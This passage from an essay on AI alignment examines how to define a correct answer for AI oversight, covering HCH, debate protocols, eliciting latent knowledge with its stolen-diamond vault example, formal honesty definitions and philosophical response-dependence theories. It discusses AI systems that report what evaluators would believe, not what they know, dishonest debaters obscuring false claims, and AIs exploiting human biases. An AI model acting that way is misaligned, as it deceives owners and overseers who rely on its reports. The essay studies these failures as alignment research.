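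Because the machine copies a man who uses the machine, the definition refers to itself. Suppose Hugh passes every question straight to the machine and repeats the reply. Then any set of answers is a fixed point, as with the judge who repeats whatever he hears. A limit on the number of levels solves this:

HCH₀(q) = what Hugh answers on his own
HCHₙ(q) = what Hugh answers when he can put questions to HCHₙ₋₁

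Each level now depends only on the one below it, and the lowest depends on Hugh alone. If Hugh always passed the question on, he would get back the answer he would have given without help.

The definition is no longer circular, but it can still give wrong answers because the copies share Hugh's mistakes. If he believes in miasma, so do they. If he has seen only the doctored footage, a million copies examining it frame by frame have no more evidence than he does. They may notice a flicker he missed, but if the thief left none, they will agree that the diamond is there.

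### Debate, and what its theorists mean by "correct"

A judge who can't factor 8,633 can still decide whether it is prime if he hears two AI systems debate the question. Once one of them says it is 89 times 97, he only has to check that multiplication. A designer could define the intended answer as the one that would win if both sides argued as well as possible. This definition refers only to what the debaters say and what the judge decides.

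Recent theoretical work gives "correct" a different meaning. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that anyone can query:

O: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}

Each question u is a string of n zeros and ones, and O(u) is the human judgment on it. A yes-or-no problem is a set L of inputs, and the correct answer for input x is yes if and only if x is in L. The debaters and the judge are algorithms that can query O, and the aim is to solve as many kinds of problem as possible with few queries.

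Suppose x is a program of 10,000 lines, and L contains every program with at least one line that a human reviewer would call a bug. Checking every line takes 10,000 queries, but if a debater points to such a line, the judge needs only one. The correct answer depends entirely on human judgments, even though nobody ever makes most of them. If the reviewer would wrongly call a good line a bug, the program still belongs to L, and "yes" is the correct answer. This is a sensible assumption for studying how efficiently debate uses human judgment, but it leaves no way to say that O is mistaken. If people who see the footage judge that the diamond is there, the theory takes that judgment as given.

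*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with a dishonest debater who splits a false claim into so many plausible parts that nobody can find the faulty one. In its protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then chooses a subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Bob can therefore express doubt about an argument without finding the flaw in it.

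The protocol is useful only for stable arguments, roughly those whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. If an argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still defeat an incorrect claim, but the protocol returns no answer to the question, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). "Correct" therefore can't simply mean "wins the debate", because a question can have a correct answer even when nobody wins the debate about it.

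The safety case doesn't treat human judgment as an oracle that can't be wrong. Its argument needs two claims about human input:

- The human input has limited systematic error "with respect to reality".
- The simulation of that input, which stands in for people during training, has limited systematic error relative to the real thing.

If people were wrong about 2% of questions, for instance, and the simulation differed from them on 3%, the simulation would be wrong about at most 5%. The sketch focuses on systematic errors because random ones should average out over training. Other judgments will correct a tired judge who sometimes misreads a sensor, but asking more judges will not help if they all believe that a locked door rules out theft. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also warns that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit people's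 biases. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* expects good human input to be one of the hardest things to secure, and leaves open how much systematic error is acceptable.

The words "with respect to reality" make this a truth-first account. The sketch also describes a limit unrelated to bias. Some truths may be accessible only to people who have learned from many examples, as a jeweller may recognise a fake without being able to say how. A debate that breaks every claim into simple steps might never reach such truths.

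### Delegating to future selves

Christiano and colleagues describe another procedure at the end of their report on the vault. By then Christiano doubted that an AI could reason well enough about a definition as abstract as his 2012 one. The newer proposal replaces the simulated person with people who might really exist:

1. The owner considers the possible futures that his AI is choosing between and picks the person in them whose decisions he would most trust. This person, H₁, will usually be a version of himself from the next day.
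2. H₁ picks H₂ in the same way. Since H₁ doesn't exist yet, the AI has to predict his choice.
3. H₂ picks H₃, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI chooses its action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

The owner only compares people much like himself, so nobody in the chain has to define wisdom. For example, he may prefer the one who had dinner to the one who didn't. The last person in the chain might understand things that the owner can't, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally.

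Christiano and colleagues don't present this as precise or necessarily desirable. They assume that the AI can keep people safe while it acquires influence on their behalf, that people are content for it to wait until they have worked out what they want, and that the people in the chain are basically reasonable. Even then, if each choice had an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong, a chain of 100 choices would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one such error. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk without AI, because everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. That is a fair defence of the chain as a way to live, but it doesn't show that the chain's result is correct.

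Christiano and colleagues also consider manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible chooses an advertisement that leads the owner, five years later, to devote his life to making them. He might look back and see nothing wrong with how he reached that decision. But he could have watched many other advertisements that seemed just as good to him beforehand, and in almost all of those futures he thinks filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea. So they suggest averaging over the futures that looked equally good in advance. This could protect him without anyone having to define manipulation or say which values are correct.

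For factual questions, the same averaging could discard the right answer. Suppose the owner might take any of a hundred walks that seem equally pleasant, but he would learn that the diamond is gone on only one of them, by meeting the thief trying to sell it. In the other 99 futures, he believes the diamond is safe. An unusual belief may be a sign of manipulation or of a lucky discovery, and the difference here is whether the diamond is gone.

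The chain also needs honest factual answers before it can start. Christiano and colleagues introduce it by assuming that somebody has already trained an AI to answer unambiguous questions about the consequences of its actions. The owner has to ask whether tomorrow's version of him really had dinner or only appears on camera with a full plate. They suggest that two AI systems could help by debating which person to trust, but this debate "bottoms out" when the debaters justify their predictions by questioning the AI's prediction model. So the chain can't be used to define what counts as an honest answer to those questions.

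### Adding observation to the procedure

The question of whether 8,633 is prime contains all the information needed to answer it. A designer can therefore specify a procedure for arithmetic that defines an answer without circularity and without her supplying any facts about the world. But she presumably still wants the procedure to get the arithmetic right. If Hugh and all his copies made the same mistake when dividing by 89, HCH would report that 8,633 is prime, and she would look for a better procedure. Being correct about arithmetic therefore still seems more like being the strongest player than being champion. The championship is a better comparison for some questions of value, where perhaps nothing makes an answer correct except that people would settle on it after careful reflection.

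For the diamond, the defender's best option is to make observation part of the procedure, as Peirce did. An inspector opens the vault, examines whatever is on the pedestal through a loupe and reports whether it is a diamond. This definition isn't circular, because the person who writes the instructions doesn't have to know what the inspector will find, and the inspector's report depends on the state of the vault, not just on his reasoning. But if the thief left a fake good enough to pass under a loupe, the inspector reports a diamond, and his report is correct by this definition. The designer can add a test of how well the stone conducts heat, and then another test for fakes that pass that one. She could instead tell the inspector to use whichever tests would reveal a theft, but he would have to know what the thief left behind to know which tests those are.

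## Taking the facts from the AI's own model of the world

The inspector doesn't know what the thief left behind, but that information may be in the world model of the AI that runs the vault, since the AI predicted the footage. A designer could therefore use the world model as the source of facts. "Fully informed" would then mean knowing whatever the AI represents about the situation, with the asker supplying the concepts.

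Eliezer Yudkowsky used this idea in an example in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. To work out what Fred would choose if he knew more, an AI combines a model of Fred's mind with its own belief that the diamond is in box B, and concludes that he would choose box B. The calculation uses only what the AI believes about the boxes, although "if he knew more" seems to refer to the truth about them.

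Fred's case is easy because he and the AI both think in terms of boxes and diamonds, so the AI's belief can replace his. If the AI's model had no category for boxes or diamonds, someone would first have to work out which of its internal states amounts to the belief that the diamond is in box B.

### Two ways to compute an answer

Christiano and colleagues study this problem in a simplified setting in which the AI and the human each have a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI has a variable for each point in space, which records what is there. A direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond and reports which of the human's values covers that point. A human simulator takes only the footage and the vault's actions from the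 AI's model and works out what the human would infer from them.

They make the contrast precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. The AI knows these rules and assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they explain these counts with a theory of objects. For example, an A has size 4 and stays still, and a D has size 5 and moves diagonally.

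Suppose somebody asks how likely it is that there is a D at a certain place and time. The two procedures compute different numbers:

Direct translator: Σₕ P_AI(h) × [1 if history h has the cell pattern for a D there and then, otherwise 0]

Human simulator: Σₕ P_AI(h) × P_human(D there and then | what people would observe in h)

Suppose the AI gives a 10% probability to histories with a D at that place and 90% to histories where other cells produce the same counts. Suppose also that people who saw those counts would be 95% confident that a D was there. The direct translator would answer 10%, and the human simulator would answer 95%.

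Neither formula refers to what is really on the grid. If a designer defines the intended answer as the direct translator's answer, she doesn't have to know where the Ds are, so she avoids the original circularity. But the direct translator needs a table that gives the cell pattern for each kind of object. Christiano and colleagues can supply this table because they invented the people and their world. Nobody has a table that links the word "diamond" to patterns inside a trained neural network.

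### When the concepts don't fit

The table is harder to write when the human's concepts don't match anything in the AI's model. Christiano and colleagues reduce this difficulty by limiting themselves to unambiguous questions, an aim they call "narrow" elicitation. They mostly want to know why things look the way they do. Footage of people leading healthy lives could be accurate, or it could come from a camera pointed at a film or from actors trained to seem happy. The AI has to say whether the ordinary explanation is correct. If it isn't, the AI may say that the cause is beyond human understanding.

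One of their examples is an AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields. A man asks it whether a chair is the one he sat on a minute ago. The AI may have no concept of a lasting object, but it should say yes, because the man explains why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05 partly by assuming it is the same chair. If someone had secretly swapped it for an identical chair, the AI would be wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. That explanation would also be wrong if someone had replaced the chair piece by piece, even though people could disagree about whether the result is the same chair.

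These verdicts suggest that a good translation should preserve the explanations people give. What this requires depends on how detailed those explanations are. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number, and tiny machines in his brain make him say seven. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people have no better account of why anyone says seven. But if Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, people assume he learned it. The explanation "he learned it at school" is false if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers such things.

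The miasma example shows how this proposal differs from asking a fully informed person. The table compares the two approaches' answers to the question of whether miasma was present at the party.

| Who answers | The guests infected one another | Somebody poisoned the guests |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | yes | yes |
| Direct translator | yes | no |
| Fully informed asker | no | no |

The human simulator answers yes in both cases because the asker would blame miasma for any such outbreak. The direct translator uses the AI's knowledge of viruses but keeps the concept of miasma, which a fully informed asker would give up. It applies that concept to whatever usually causes the pattern that the asker blames on bad air, so it distinguishes the two cases in the way he presumably cares about. But it also reports that miasma was present, although miasma does not exist.

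Keeping the asker's concepts can hide changes the asker might care about, even when those concepts refer to something real. Until the nineteenth century, people used the word "jade" for two different minerals without knowing it. If an AI in 1763 had turned a man's jade from one mineral into the other, a faithful translator would have told him that his jade was still in the vault. He might have objected if he had known the difference, but he had no words to ask about it.

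### Who decides that a translation is correct

Let m be the state of the AI's world model after it has predicted the footage, and let c be a translation that turns such states into descriptions in the asker's concepts. The proposal is then:

intended answer to q = Answer(q, c(m))

Answer(q, d) is what the asker would say to question q if she accepted description d. Almost all the difficulty is in c, because if d includes a statement like "there is no diamond on the pedestal", she only has to read off the answer.

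Many functions turn a network's states into descriptions of vaults, and the designer needs the correct one. If she calls a translation correct when it gives true descriptions whenever the AI's model is accurate, she is using truth to define the intended answer, and she must also explain what makes the model accurate. If she calls it correct when someone who understood the AI's model would agree with it, she is assuming that this person already has the correct translation, because understanding the model here means being able to tell which of its states are ones where the diamond is gone. The phrase "someone who understood what was happening in the world" therefore assumes a correct translation of what the AI represents, rather than the truth about the diamond.

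This still seems like progress. Whether the diamond is gone can change from one night to the next, but one translation can serve for every night and every vault. People can test the translation on vaults they can inspect, but it also has to be correct for undetectable thefts, where they can't test it.

Giving the judge the AI's world model might not remove the need for translation. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of better-informed people who could label the training examples. The first operates the vault herself and so knows about tricks that an observer would miss. The next has AI assistants who do research and teach her what they find. The last adopts whatever changes to her own model of the world most improve her predictions, which would make her about as well informed as the AI. But the most accurate model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and someone who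 adopted it could predict every frame of the footage without being able to say whether the diamond was there.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code that simulates our universe. We might eventually find the parts of the code that correspond to tables and people, and the match might then be obvious. They find this plausible but want to know how people would recognise the right match, and don't have an answer.

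### Too many translations

A logician would describe the training answers as a set of sentences and the AI's internal states as objects that the sentences might be about. Training is then a search for an interpretation, a kind of dictionary, that makes the sentences true, and usually more than one interpretation does.

Suppose an AI has one variable for whether a carbon crystal is on the pedestal and another for whether the picture looks like a diamond. The training data covers the first three nights.

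| Night | Crystal on the pedestal | Picture looks like a diamond | Human's label for "the diamond is there" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | yes | yes | yes |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | no | no | no |
| A thief gives up at the door | yes | yes | yes |
| A skilled thief leaves a fake picture | no | yes | none |

All three labels are true whether a dictionary links "the diamond is there" to the crystal variable or to the picture variable. The two dictionaries give different answers only for the fourth night, which has no label.

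More training data would rule out some wrong dictionaries, but not one built to fit the labels. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. A translator could therefore predict what the graders will say and construct a dictionary that makes it true. The translator would always report the AI's states correctly according to that dictionary, but the dictionary would be useless. Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in *Reason, Truth and History*. He reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" so that in the actual world they refer to cherries and trees, while "a cat is on a mat" remains true in exactly the same circumstances. He concluded that fixing the truth of whole sentences doesn't fix what their words refer to.

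David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1984 that some things are more natural than others and so better candidates for what a word refers to. Cats, for example, are a more natural group than things that are cats in some circumstances and cherries in others. An engineer could apply a similar idea by making training favour simple translations over ones that link "diamond" to crystals on some nights and eggs on others.

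The simplest program that fits the labels may be the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues show how this could happen in the Game of Life. The direct translator has to store the whole cell pattern for each kind of object, so its table becomes ten times larger if the objects do. The human simulator stores only people's rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler.

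Preferring fast programs has a similar weakness. Looking up the diamond in the AI's model should usually be faster than simulating a person's reasoning. But suppose a robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with it, the AI can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether he takes it. A program that stops as soon as it can predict people's belief would then say that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues still think the problem may be solvable, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that someone could solve it even for the worst case.

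A designer could also ask researchers to study the network's mechanisms, so that the dictionary has to match how the AI uses each variable. The network's training history might help too, just as "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846. If researchers saw that a variable formed while the AI was learning to recognise diamonds, they would have some reason to link it to the word "diamond". I think studying the network is the most promising reply to the logician, because it uses evidence that doesn't come from the graders' answers. But it makes the researchers the new informed judges. If they consistently misread the network, a translator trained on their work will repeat their mistakes.

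### Doing without a definition of knowledge

Some critics doubt that anyone has specified "the real answer". A guard who reports that nobody entered a data centre may mean that nobody unauthorised did, and whether his answer is right depends on what the asker had in mind. On this view, every standard for a right answer is some human's standard, so a "real" answer is only another human answer.

Translating and simulating still differ despite this ambiguity. If an intruder entered the data centre and then erased the record of her visit, "nobody entered" is wrong on any ordinary reading, even though everyone who checked the record would say it.

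Christiano and colleagues rely on clear cases of this kind. They have no formal definition of what an AI knows, and don't expect one until somebody has solved the problem. In their method, one person proposes a way of training an honest AI and another looks for a case where it fails. A failure counts only if the AI understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and has the information to do better. They argue that every proposal so far fails in such a case, so nobody yet needs a definition to settle borderline ones. They think the field will have made significant progress by the time people have to argue about whether the AI "really knew".

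This is a sensible way to find faulty training methods, but it doesn't define the intended answer, because the researchers can recognise each failure only by knowing the whole story. They invented the scenario, so they know that the robber took the diamond. Their informal signs that an AI knows something also refer to the facts. One sign is that some feature of the AI's computation reliably varies with the thing the question is about, and that this correlation helps the AI perform well. To apply this sign to diamonds, somebody has to compare the AI's states with where diamonds actually are.

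### Demski on what makes a translation good

In *ELK Thought Dump* (2022; ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that the problem is mainly about meaning. He finds Tarski's statements of little help because they don't explain how a sentence's words connect to the world.

Philosophers sometimes imagine a "radical interpreter" who knows all the physical facts and must work out what a language means. Demski thinks this interpreter is too powerful, since the scenario assumes that she can see reality without describing it in any language. He prefers to imagine an ordinary person, Alice, who can judge whether Bob's beliefs are true only by comparing them with her own. A commenter objected that this shows only whether Alice and Bob agree, not whether Bob is right. Demski had already conceded that explaining objective truth would remain a separate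 puzzle.

Alice and Bob need a shared language to compare beliefs. "The door is on the left" depends on which way the speaker is facing, while "the door is to the west" doesn't. Demski calls the second kind of description a third-person perspective. The translator's job is to put the AI's beliefs into the third-person perspective that humans share. He admits that this doesn't yet explain what makes a translation good or bad.

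One suggestion is to identify what parts of the AI's model represent by matching their effects to causes and effects in the world. If changing one part affects the rest of the model as a change in air pressure affects a hurricane, that part may represent air pressure. This works for a model that simulates a storm forwards in time. But an AI may also reason backwards, from today's damage to yesterday's wind, and then the order of causes inside the computer no longer matches the order in the storm.

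Demski also considers Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, on which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, she wouldn't believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. Suppose an AI sees someone push the first in a row of dominoes and predicts that the last will fall. If someone had held up the last domino out of the AI's sight, the AI would still have predicted that it would fall, so on one reading of Nozick it doesn't know that the domino will fall. Demski therefore replaces "would" with a correlation, which measures how closely the AI's state varies with whether the last domino falls across the cases that might arise. This gives a way to translate the AI's states, on which a state that occurs almost only when the diamond is gone means that the diamond is gone.

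Someone has to supply probabilities for this correlation that cover the AI's whole computation, the events people ask about, and many ways the world might be built, including ones that fit the AI's concepts better than they fit ours. Demski points out that whoever knows the probability of "the diamond is gone" in each of those worlds has already solved a translation problem.

His last version takes the probabilities from people:

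answer to X = P_human(X | a complete record of the AI's computation)

This version of the informed-judgment definition uses a record of the AI's computation as the judge's information. It is one of the least circular versions. The record is a list of numbers that anyone can specify without knowing where the diamond is, and the rules of probability specify how an ideal reasoner would learn from it. The judge uses her own beliefs to work out what the numbers indicate, so nobody has to tell her how to translate them.

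Demski calls the proposal "a bit absurd", since it amounts to having people examine the network and think for as long as they need. He defends it by arguing that the ideal reasoner would already be using any better method that people could come to trust, and that people would have no reason to adopt a method they could never come to trust.

That argument shows that people couldn't rationally prefer another method, but not that this one gives correct answers. A judge who starts out nearly certain that miasma causes flu may read the AI's record of a virus as a record of miasma, and more thinking might not change her mind. The ideal reasoner may also learn too much. For example, it might decode an encrypted message in the record that the AI never managed to read, and report something the AI didn't know. Demski sees a related difficulty in limiting the judge's reasoning to what the AI has worked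 out without already knowing what that is.

### A formal definition of honesty

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to define an honest answer exactly. These diagrams show variables as points, with arrows from each variable to the ones it affects. Some variables describe the world, others are the AI's decisions, and one is its reward. The definition uses two diagrams, one showing how the world works and the other showing the AI's model of how it works.

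In their main example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks what the weather is like. Nobody has measured the sunshine. Let Y be the variable in question and o the AI's observations. An answer y is honest if and only if:

P_AI(Y = y | o) ≥ P_AI(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′

If the AI gives sunshine a probability of 60%, rain 20% and fog 20%, the honest answer is "sunshine". It is truthful only if the sun is actually shining. An answer can therefore be honest without being true, and the definition of honesty refers only to the AI's own probabilities. (It also allows a flat "yes" from an AI that is 51% sure the diamond is there. Friedl and colleagues note that a question about the AI's degree of confidence would need a different definition.)

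They illustrate the gap with two honest football referees. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he repeats one of their rare mistakes because he lacks the information to correct it. The second has perfect linesmen, but his model of the world is wrong. He believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call.

Their first main result is, roughly, that if an AI's observations are enough to determine the right answer and the AI is capable enough, its honest answers are also true. The argument builds on an earlier proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that, under certain conditions, an agent that performs nearly perfectly however its environment shifts must have a nearly accurate causal model of it. If an accurate model would give the right answer a probability of 100%, a nearly accurate one will give it more than 50%, so the right answer will be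 the AI's best guess.

The other results concern training. If evaluators make mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will learn to give the answers the evaluators would approve instead of the honest ones. Even if the evaluators make no mistakes during training, the AI may learn to do this if they would make mistakes in other situations. For example, an engineer may label every program in the training data correctly but miss subtle bugs elsewhere. An AI that predicts the engineer's label will then score as well in training as one that predicts whether the code works.

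The second result establishes only a possibility, and it applies only to training methods that don't favour one equally capable AI over another. A method that examined the AI's internal states, or favoured faster programs, could do so. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the remedies that Christiano and colleagues discuss, although it shows why good feedback isn't enough.

The definition needs no translation, because the AI and its developers are assumed to use the same variables. Every variable has a unique name, and a question consists of one of those names, so in the notation used above, c changes nothing. This makes the results of Friedl and colleagues more worrying, because training can fail to produce honest answers even when the AI and its developers share a language.

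### Reading beliefs out of an AI

One could instead try to define an AI's beliefs first and then require it to report them. Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Some identify beliefs with internal representations, and others with dispositions to behave in certain ways. Under these two definitions, a language model could have different beliefs. It might have an internal state that tracks whether the diamond is gone and still act in every observable way as if the diamond were safe.

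In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), David Chalmers proposes that researchers aim for "thought logging", a running record of an AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. An entry might read "believes that the diamond is gone". If the log were complete and accurate, the designer could use the relevant entry to define the intended answer. But each entry is a sentence in a human language, so whoever builds the log has to decide which sentence describes which internal state.

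In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues tried to extract this information directly by training language models, which they call activation oracles, to answer ordinary questions about another model's internal activity. This is close to building a direct translator, but the training still relies on questions whose answers somebody can supply, so in principle it leaves open how the oracle will answer other questions. Richens and colleagues, in "General Agents Contain World Models" (2025), proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. That supports the assumption that there is something to translate, but the states of the environment already have labels in their proof, so it doesn't show which states of an unfamiliar model should be labelled "the diamond is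 gone".

### When the AI is wrong

Even if someone finds the correct translation, the AI's own beliefs may be wrong. If the AI that advises Fred wrongly believes that the diamond is in box A, it will conclude that a better-informed Fred would choose box A. The calculation is correct, but this "informed" Fred would choose the wrong box. Similarly, if a thief fools the vault's AI as well as its owner, a direct translator will faithfully report the AI's false belief that the diamond is safe.

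Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count this as a failure, because they ask only that the AI not give an answer when it clearly knows a better one. That is a reasonable goal for training, since questioning an AI can't reveal information it doesn't have. But the owner asked where his diamond is, not where the AI thinks it is, and he cares about the AI's opinion because he expects it to be accurate.

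The difference is clearer when there are two AIs. Suppose one has worked out that the thief came through the roof, while the other is unaware that anyone was there. If being informed means knowing what the AI represents, the owner's question has two intended answers, one for each AI. He could sensibly choose the AI that has better predicted what people find when they open vaults, but he would be choosing it for its accuracy. Or he could ask what either AI would believe if it were fully informed, but then he would have to explain what "fully informed" means for an AI.

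## The case that the circle is harmless

A defender who can't explain "fully informed" without mentioning truth may decide that she doesn't need to. Some circular statements are informative, and the usual example is about colour:

A thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal viewers in normal light.

The word "red" appears on both sides of the statement, so no one can learn from it which things are red. But unlike "a thing is red if and only if it is red", the statement implies that a white wall under a red lamp isn't red and that a ripe tomato in a dark cupboard still is.

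A circular definition can convey something even to someone who doesn't already know what the word means. Suppose she learns only that a thing is "gruk", a made-up word, if and only if it would look gruk to normal viewers in normal light. She can work out that she should look at a thing, not weigh it, to find out whether it is gruk, and that she should take it to a window if the lamp is dim. She still needs someone to show her a few gruk things. The informed-judgment definition might be useful in the same way. It directs a designer towards people who know more, even if nobody can explain "know" without "true".

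### Which side comes first

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. Euthyphro thinks the act is pious because the gods love it, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is pious. Crispin Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*. The "if and only if" statement is consistent with both views.

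Ideal observer theorists take Euthyphro's side about right and wrong. As Kawall explains, they hold that the observers' approval makes an act right rather than just detecting that it is right. Socrates' side is more plausible for the diamond, since a fully informed asker would conclude that it is gone because it *is* gone. Jokes seem closer to Euthyphro's side, since nobody expects a joke to be funny if no suitable audience finds it funny.

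In the 1980s, David Wiggins and John McDowell argued that people don't always have to choose which of two concepts explains the other. McDowell held that when it's true to call a thing red, that's because the thing is disposed to look a certain way. But nobody can describe that way of looking without using the concept of red, since a thing that looks red is one that seems to *be* red. People therefore learn the two concepts together, and neither explains the other. McDowell called this a "no-priority view".

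Wiggins made a similar claim about being funny and being amused. Being amused means finding something funny, not just laughing, since people also laugh when they are nervous or being tickled. In turn, a pun and a pratfall may have nothing in common except that they amuse people. Wiggins thought that such properties and responses develop together. As people argue about jokes, they notice more and come to enjoy some they would once have missed.

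This circle leaves room for mistakes. McDowell stressed that a value *merits* a response, and doesn't merely produce one as a colour does. A joke may get a big laugh at a drunken party without deserving one. A critic will ask what "deserving" means, and the no-priority theorist can't answer without mentioning funniness. But the theorist can point out that people still give each other reasons, for example that the joke only repeats the comedian's last one.

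The diamond doesn't fit this view well. A chemist can explain what a diamond is by describing how its carbon atoms are arranged, without mentioning anybody who recognises diamonds. Explaining what it is to recognise a diamond, however, requires saying what a diamond is, so the explanation of diamonds has to come first. "Depressed" fits better. Psychiatrists have revised their concept of depression and their ways of recognising it together, and perhaps neither could have developed alone. A designer who asks what an informed psychiatrist would say about a patient may therefore have to accept that being well informed about depression includes being good at judging such cases.

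### Pettit on what a word picks out

Philip Pettit gives people's responses a more limited role. In his 1991 account, "red" refers to whichever property makes things look red to normal observers in normal circumstances. People's responses determine which property the word refers to, but they don't create it. If that property is a physical feature of surfaces, a ruby could have had it before any animal had eyes.

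Saul Kripke's account of names helps explain the difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes it, people can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for the man who committed certain murders without making "Jack the Ripper" mean "the man who committed those murders". If he had died as a child, he would have murdered nobody but still been the same man. Similarly, people can use how things look to pick out a property that doesn't consist in how anything looks.

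Pettit also explains how people can settle which conditions are normal without first knowing what colour anything is. Suppose Anna says a scarf is red and Ben says it is brown. They take their disagreement to mean that something is interfering with one of them, and they find that Ben is standing under a yellow street lamp. The colours people see under such lamps often differ from those they see elsewhere and those other people see, so Anna and Ben stop trusting them. They don't need to have heard of normal conditions, which Pettit regards as a theorist's description of what they do. He calls accounts of this kind "ethocentric", because they rely on people's habits of responding and correcting one another.

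The method may fail. Frank Jackson and Pettit added in 2002 that observers may not converge on a single property, even in conditions we have independent reasons to call favourable. If they don't, the word may not refer to anything.

A designer could use this account to explain how an asker's responses help determine which kind of stone "diamond" refers to. The circle is harmless here because the asker's verdict doesn't have to settle what is in the vault.

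Judging colour still differs from identifying diamonds. Pettit thinks anyone can work out a priori that a thing is red if and only if it looks red in normal conditions, so something that looks red in those conditions can't turn out to be green. But a stone that looks like a diamond to everyone in daylight can turn out to be cubic zirconia, a synthetic crystal. So an asker who has fixed the meaning of "diamond" can still apply the word to the wrong stone.

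### Wright's four tests

In *Truth and Objectivity*, Wright looks for a way to tell when Euthyphro's side is right. He first has to repair the statement about colour because of a problem raised by the philosopher Mark Johnston. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. When someone turns on the light to get a proper look, it turns green. It was red, but nobody would have judged it red in good light. This is another case of the conditional fallacy. Wright responds by moving the conditions to the front:

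If conditions C hold, then: x is red ↔ S judges that x is red

S can be any observer. This formula doesn't cover the chameleon in the dark, but it is correct once the light is on. Wright then asks whether S's judgment determines the colour or only tracks it, and proposes four tests.

One test is whether people can know a priori, just by thinking about it, that the formula is true. Wright thinks they can for colour, because anyone with the concept of red can work out that red things are the ones people judge to be red in good conditions. If people had to discover by experiment that careful observers get colours right, the colours would presumably be separate from the judgments.

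Another test is whether the conditions are described substantively. If they are described only as "whatever it takes to judge correctly", the formula is true of anything, including the weight of the moon. Wright's conditions for colour include the light found outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must pay attention, have normal eyesight and not doubt that the conditions hold. Wright chooses statistically normal conditions because "ideal" ones tend to mean conditions in which people get the answer right.

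The conditions also have to be independent of the facts in dispute. They can't require, for instance, that the object's colour stays the same while S looks at it, because that assumes the object has a colour before S judges it. But they can require S to have the concept of red, which uses the word "red" without assuming that any particular object is red. Wright's account can therefore be circular in its wording and still meet this requirement.

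The last test is that there must be no better explanation of the link between judgment and fact. Wright's example of a failure is pain. A person who has the concept of pain is in pain if and only if she judges that she is. This link passes the other tests, but it holds because people are directly aware of their own pains, not because their judgments put them in pain.

With shape, judgments only track the facts. To judge whether a box is square, an observer has to look at it from several positions, and the box has to keep its shape while she walks round it. That assumes the box already has a shape. Wright suggests that a group of observers standing in different places could avoid this problem by all looking at the same moment. But the formula still isn't a priori, because people can also measure the sides and angles, and they trust the ruler over their eyes. They had to learn from experience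 that careful looking agrees with measuring.

### Applying the tests to the diamond and the joke

Calling a judge "fully informed" about the diamond could mean that she knows every truth, or that she has studied the footage attentively in good conditions. The table compares both judges with a listener who hears a joke clearly, understands its language and references, isn't exhausted or grieving, and hasn't heard it before.

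| Test | Diamond: judge who knows every truth | Diamond: attentive judge of the footage | Joke: suitable listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can know the link a priori | passes | fails | passes if suitable listeners agree |
| The conditions are described in substance | fails | passes | passes |
| The conditions are independent of the disputed fact | fails | passes | passes |
| Nothing else explains the link better | fails | fails | probably passes |

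People can know a priori that the judge who knows every truth will be right, but only because "knows" guarantees it. Someone who believes that the diamond is gone meets this condition only if it is gone. The judge of the footage meets conditions that anyone can check, but a skilled thief can fool her. When she is right, the best explanation is that the camera recorded what was there.

Chalmers's base facts do somewhat better, because they pass the test of substance and, if he is right, the a priori test too. But they have to be true of the actual vault, so whether the judge meets the conditions still depends on where the diamond is. The positions of the atoms also explain why the judge's verdict is right. In Wright's terms, "diamond" seems to work much like "square", and jewellers trust instruments over their eyes.

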